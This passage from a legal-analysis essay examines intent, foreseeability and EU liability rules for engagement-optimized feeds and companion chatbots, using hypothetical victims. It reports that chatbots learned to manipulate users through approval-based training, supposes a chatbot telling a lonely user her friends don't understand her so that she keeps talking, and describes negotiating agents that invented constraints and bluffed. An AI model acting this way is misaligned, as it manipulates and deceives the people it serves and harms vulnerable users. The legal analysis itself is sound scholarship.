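Hilbert thinks there is plenty of human intention behind an AI system. He divides its making and use into five layers, and people make deliberate decisions at each one. The table shows these layers for the video app.

| Layer | Decision in the video app |
|---|---|
| Objective | The team chooses time spent |
| Training | Developers train the model on viewing data that contains nothing about sleep |
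| Deployment | The company offers the feed to fifteen-year-olds, with no limit at night |
| Use | The girl keeps watching |
| Care after release | The company leaves the feed running after the analyst's proof |

For each layer, a court would then ask what the party did intentionally, whether that conduct caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. The degree of fault depends on how specific the party's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

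Hilbert explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die that can land on only one face intends that result, while the maker of a fair die chooses the range of results but not any single roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, the maker of the fair die did not choose when that would happen but could calculate how often it would. (Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for one chosen number. For any number it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%.) A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training. The developer is responsible for those odds and for warning people about dangerous outputs.

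For engagement-maximizing feeds, Hilbert divides responsibility between the company that deploys the feed and the people who use it, or their parents. If the company warns users about addiction and offers a less addictive alternative, more of the responsibility could shift to users. Ayres and Balkin are stricter, holding that a warning does not excuse careless design. Their position suits a feed better, because a fifteen-year-old can read a warning about compulsive use and still be unable to stop.

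The central objection to Hilbert is that choosing an objective is different from choosing its side effects. The team chose time spent as its objective, not insomnia, just as the man at the pump chose only to supply water. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends, but that remark covers only means. In the same essay, *War and Murder*, Anscombe defends the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. By that distinction, an illness the team only foresaw is not intentional.

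Hilbert's grading is meant to answer this objection. The intentions he traces are design decisions, and a party's fault for the outcome depends on what it knew or should have known, so he does not treat every side effect as deliberate. But fault then depends mostly on foreseeability, and "should have known" is the standard for negligence, which requires no intention to harm. A court can use the five layers to decide whose decisions to examine and which records to request, but the layers do not show that anyone intended an injury.

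One of Hilbert's own examples shows that choosing a proxy deliberately doesn't settle whether the designers were at fault. A health care algorithm used patients' past costs as a proxy for how much care they needed, and Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to receive the same help. The designers chose the proxy on purpose, but Hilbert does not attribute the bias to malice. Whether they were at fault depends on whether a careful team would have checked that equally sick patients had equal costs.

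A team that targets "time spent after midnight by users under 16" has chosen something closer to the harm than a team that targets time spent in general. But specificity and knowledge can conflict as criteria for intent. One company might specifically intend to make users feel guilty when they try to leave, and write messages to do so, without foreseeing that anyone would fall ill. Another might choose a general target and keep it after its own researchers prove the harm. Hilbert does not explain how to combine the two criteria, although tort law would normally treat the second company more severely.

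His treatment of surprising behavior has a similar problem. He argues that if a system develops unexpected behavior in pursuit of a goal someone gave it, that person becomes more responsible. This is hard to reconcile with grading responsibility by foreseeability, at least the first time the behavior appears. Once people have seen it, they have less excuse for keeping the same goal.

Hilbert, who has been an expert witness in litigation over social media algorithms, also proposes shifting the burden of proof to the company. If an AI system caused a foreseeable type of harm, courts would presume that it was defective unless the company showed that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer alternative. He also calls for a specialized agency that could act before people are harmed. In support, he cites a child safety benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 8% for handling emotional grooming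 and manipulation, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. He concludes that such scores reflect commercial choices. The scores show that a much safer model was possible by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, but not that OpenAI could have built one in 2024. The later drop doesn't prove a deliberate choice either, because retraining can make a model worse by accident.

### Gervais and Nay: treat some AI conduct as intentional

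In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay start from the premise that legal intent was never simply a matter of what went on in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule.

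They suggest five factors that favor doing so:

- The system chooses its own methods without human control at the time.
- It keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
- Its design leads people to trust or rely on it.
- Nobody can adequately explain its behavior.
- Its users are vulnerable, or the stakes are high.

The AI would not become a legal person, so it would have no rights and pay no damages. Courts would attribute its conduct to a developer, a deployer or someone else involved, much as they hold employers liable for what employees do at work. They would apply the label separately for each legal purpose, so a court could treat the same conduct as intentional for a tort claim but not for a criminal charge.

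Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. They asked an AI agent to build a small web server 50 times and introduced failures such as missing software and file permission errors. The agent often changed its methods but never replaced its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software license, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. One reason for caution is that an AI coding tool ran the experiments and the initial evaluation with little human guidance.

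The negotiation results are better evidence of what a company can foresee than of what an agent intends. A business that has read them can't easily claim surprise when its negotiating agent bluffs. Persistence is weaker evidence of a particular intention, because it would not satisfy the formal tests of a model's intent on its own.

The factors also measure different things. Persistence has some bearing on whether a system has a goal, but opacity does not. If nobody can explain why a chatbot encouraged a user, that is a good reason to make the company prove it was careful, but not to conclude that the encouragement was intentional. Users' vulnerability is a reason for a stricter duty of care, whatever the system's goal.

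Gervais and Nay apply their view to engagement. They write that if a developer programs a chatbot to maximize "session time" and it succeeds by exploiting users' emotional vulnerabilities, the resulting harm is "the successful execution of the design goal." That description arguably fits the exploitation, which produces the longer sessions, but it does not necessarily fit the harm. A user who becomes depressed may talk to the chatbot less, which works against the goal. Their argument justifies holding the company responsible for its design, but it does not show that the injury itself was part of achieving the goal.

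### The video app under each proposal

The proposals differ most when we compare the app at launch, when nobody foresaw the illness, with the app after the analyst's proof.

| Proposal | At launch | After the analyst's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The company is liable if a careful team would have checked how the feed affected its heaviest users. | Leaving the feed running is very probably unreasonable, so the company is liable under the same standard. |
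| Hilbert | The team intended to raise time spent. Its fault for the illness is negligence at most. | The fault of those who kept the objective rises toward knowledge. |
| Gervais and Nay | A court may treat the feed's influence on users as intentional for some tort purposes and attribute it to the company. | The attribution is the same, and there is a stronger case that the people in charge were reckless. |

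Ayres and Balkin's approach would be the easiest for the girl's family to use, because they could win without proving what anyone at the company was thinking. But it doesn't distinguish a team that ignored proof from one that forgot to check. That difference matters for punitive damages, which require a California jury to find something like the malice found in Kaley's case. Hilbert's grading captures the change over time better. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the launch could count as intentional even though nobody expected an illness, which may make a careless company look worse than it was.

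### Corporate knowledge and wilful blindness

Hilbert's grading depends on what a party knew, and in a large company that knowledge may be spread among many employees. Suppose an analyst knows that the heaviest users watch distressing videos, a researcher knows that such videos keep teenagers awake, and an engineer knows that next week's update will show more of them, but no one has put these facts together.

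Gervais and Nay cite a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. This collective knowledge doctrine would let a court conclude that the video company knew about the danger. But in 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the doctrine in a fraud case because it can make a company guilty even when each of its employees is innocent. The doctrine also can't establish purpose, because combining what employees knew doesn't show a purpose that none of them had.

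The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a person or company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who thinks the feed is probably making teenagers ill, and cancels a study so that no proof will exist, may meet both requirements. Simply never thinking to run a study meets neither and is at most negligence.

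Gervais and Nay go further, arguing that a company's failure to stress-test an AI system in a high-risk setting may support an inference that the company was aware of the risk. The inference seems too broad when a company overlooked a test, but it is reasonable when staff asked for one and someone refused.

The doctrine of wilful blindness also reduces a company's incentive to avoid studying its users' health. Such research creates evidence against the company, which could otherwise plead ignorance. The doctrine makes that defence less reliable, but it does not remove the limit on statistical knowledge. A canceled study that would have predicted 500 illnesses among 50 million users would still not have identified which users would become ill.

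### The responsibility gap and foreseeable categories

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control it, because it keeps changing through experience. Matthias concluded that neither they nor anyone else could fairly be blamed for some of its actions.

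Hilbert denies that present systems have such a gap, because they all depend on human decisions. But Matthias could accept that people choose the objectives, since his point was about control over what follows. A better reply for engagement-optimized products is that companies keep watching them after release. The video app's team perhaps could not predict the first illness, but it could measure users' health and change the feed. Any gap is therefore widest at launch and shrinks as evidence arrives. Society can also compensate victims without blaming anyone. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled funds, and Hilbert points to the American vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

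In negligence claims, the gap lets a company argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines this argument for AI agents that act with little or no human oversight and cause personal injury. In one hypothetical, an agent that controls a home's devices turns on the stove while the resident is asleep. The developer may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events. Abungu proposes that courts ask instead whether the general category of harm was foreseeable.

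The argument for this relies on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Developers often choose methods that perform well but are hard to interpret or predict. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of unpredictability they built in. Courts should therefore readily accept that developers owe a duty of care to people whom their agents might injure through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They should still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote from that carelessness.

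Foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the category of harm. Almost any harm is foreseeable if the category is "harm to users," but almost none is if the category is as specific as "insomnia caused by a feed that learned to show distressing videos to distressed teenagers." For the video app, "illness from compulsive use" is a sensible middle course, because a careful team could test for that risk without predicting how the feed would produce it.

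Abungu's argument about abstraction choices applies only partly to feeds, because some of their unpredictability comes from people. Facebook's 2018 points formula could be written on one page, but the company's staff still could not be sure how publishers and political parties would respond to it. A more interpretable ranking model would not have solved that problem. The company's fault is easier to establish from what it did after the responses became visible, because it no longer had to predict them.

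## European rules that do not depend on intent

Under three European Union laws, a company can be responsible for harm from an engagement-optimized product even if nobody there wanted or expected it. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for defective products, including software. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to find and reduce risks in their own design. Because these rules don't depend on intent, most of the argument is about what counts as a defect or a manipulative technique, and whether the product caused the harm.

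### Software as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

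Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the preamble lists AI systems as an example. That goes further than Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, which treated Character.AI as a product only for some claims. But the preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is also information, but a trained tendency to agree with users is probably part of the software.

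A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. A company therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that a harmful behavior surprised it when it first appeared.

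A company does have a narrower defence. In most cases it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. For a chatbot trained on user approval, this would be hard to prove after the experiments Williams and colleagues published in 2024.

The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble describes this as damage that a medical expert has certified and that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. This would include clinical depression but not wasted evenings.

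Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot in 2027 after training it on users' approval. Lena, a student, comes to depend on it and talks to it for five hours a day. She stops seeing her friends, and after eight months a psychiatrist diagnoses her with severe depression. She can claim compensation for the depression without showing that dependence on a chatbot is a recognized illness.

### Disclosure and the presumptions

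Lena has her chat logs, but only the company has its test results. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link under certain conditions, and the company can rebut these presumptions.

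| What the court presumes | Condition | Lena's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Applies if the company withholds its data on heavy users |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Arguable if the chatbot breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulation |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | Unlikely, because the chatbot did what its training rewarded |
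| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Disputed, because depression has many causes |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Depends on what "likely" means and on her medical history |

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Engagement-optimized products rarely fail so visibly, so plaintiffs will probably rely more on the other presumptions.

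The last one is the most useful for complex software, but proving what happened to one person is still difficult. Suppose the defect accounts for a third of the cases of severe depression among the chatbot's heavy users. If "likely" means more likely than not, Lena can't trigger the presumption of a causal link with this figure alone, but she could with 60%. The directive gives no percentage, so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

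Evidence about Lena herself could make up for weak statistics. In a 2017 case about whether a hepatitis B vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer causation from circumstantial evidence, such as the timing of the illness and the lack of family history, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. But they could not treat such facts as automatic proof. Lena would have a stronger case if she had been well before she used the chatbot.

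The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability to Lena on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if her own fault contributed, so a company could still try to use a user's conduct as a defence.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as those against a business that carelessly uses an AI system someone else made. A court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant established the fault and showed that the output had led to the damage, and if it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.

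The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own rules. The presumption would have given only limited help with engagement harms. It would have connected careless training to a chatbot's words, but Lena would still have had to prove that the words contributed to her depression.

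### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behavior. Lawmakers broadened the text, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The final version, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, refers to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. An effect is therefore enough for that part of the test, but the ban has further conditions:

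- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to make intent a requirement after all. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) mostly avoid this by basing the test on what a technique is designed to do or objectively aims at. They also cover systems that learn to manipulate without their provider intending it, for example because manipulation scores better in training on human feedback. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate this way. But the guidelines are not binding, and the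 Court of Justice could decide that "purposefully" requires more.

Suppose Lena's chatbot has learned to tell her that her friends don't understand her whenever she mentions meeting them, because she then stays and talks. If this leads her to cut them off, and her health suffers badly, the ban could apply even though no one at the company wanted that reply. It would be much harder to apply the ban to a chatbot that was just pleasant company. Lena could come to depend on it over hundreds of ordinary evenings, and a regulator might struggle to identify a manipulative technique or a decision she would not otherwise have made.

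The AI Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, whether or not they use a manipulative technique. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give children personalized, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. This is very close to optimizing for engagement, but Lena is an adult, and loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability.

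### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

A large platform can break the Digital Services Act by failing to look for a harm, even if nobody can prove that a particular user suffered it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), these risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

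On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It criticized TikTok for not adequately assessing how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations could harm users. It also thought that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and that users could too easily dismiss its screen-time tools. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), Stokel-Walker quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen describing platforms as responsible for "the effects they can have on their users".

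The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The recommender change would alter the ranking objective, which Meta's settlement with the American states mostly leaves unchanged. But the announcement does not specify what the system should optimize instead, or how to measure whether it had become less engagement-oriented.

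On 6 November, the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports the Commission's concern that the recommendation algorithm could expose children and vulnerable people to harmful content. Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, gives the example of a user who taps "not interested" under a weight-loss video but may keep getting videos on the subject. This is close to the case of the fifteen-year-old whose feed showed her distressing videos. Her lawyers in the United States would have to argue about whether the law protects ranking, while the Commission can treat ranking as a risk that the platform had to assess.

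All three findings remain preliminary in December 2026. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The findings do not help Lena much, because the Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, and a chatbot that writes its own replies does not obviously fit that definition. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a consumer law with a wider reach, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative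 provisions.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces designed in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The test concerns the likely result and does not mention the designer's purpose. Consumer law usually protects buying decisions, which would leave out someone who scrolls for free. But the draft also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

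The proposal is milder on addictive features. It mainly requires companies to provide an off switch for them, though it recognizes that autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, objects that companies might use the switch as a defence for manipulative design, and that users would still have to protect themselves. People who can't stop using a product are among the least likely to turn off the features that keep them using it.

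The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. After adoption, companies would have 12 months before the law applied.

### The case against judging by effects

Critics object that companies can't tell in advance what such rules forbid. Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that the Digital Services Act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. A company that read only the duty to reduce systemic risks might not have realized it had to turn off autoplay. Morgan accepts that the harm is real, but doubts that a court would uphold the findings against Meta. He would prefer the Commission to publish guidelines first. He also thinks the findings are partly an opening offer in a negotiation, because a final decision might not come until 2027 or later.

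Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 partly answer Morgan's objection in the case of minors. Issued under a different article of the act, they advise platforms to turn off autoplay by default for minors and not to expose them to endless scrolling. A company that read them could hardly be surprised by the Commission's view of children's feeds. The objection is stronger for adults, and for any fine that covers conduct before the guidelines came out.

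These rules could also lead companies to remove useful features to avoid liability. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use could apply to books and television. A cautious chatbot company might stop its product from remembering a lonely user's troubles, although some users benefit from this. The risk is smaller under the AI Act, where the conditions of impaired decisions and significant harm exclude most engaging products. It is greater under a rule that relies on the word "excessive" alone, but that rule would mostly require an off switch, which would be only a small inconvenience to satisfied users.

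ITIF also objects that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause it. Existing laws do not require proof of addiction, though the objection would be a serious problem for any rule that did. Lena can claim for depression, and a platform must assess foreseeable effects before anyone has proved them. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that the incentives of engagement-driven businesses predictably lead to manipulative and addictive design, which supports making companies check for harm early.

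Proving that a particular feature made someone ill matters more when a rule ignores intent. Showing that a design has predictable effects does not prove this. Companies could supply much of the evidence if their A/B tests measured sleep or mood as well as time spent.
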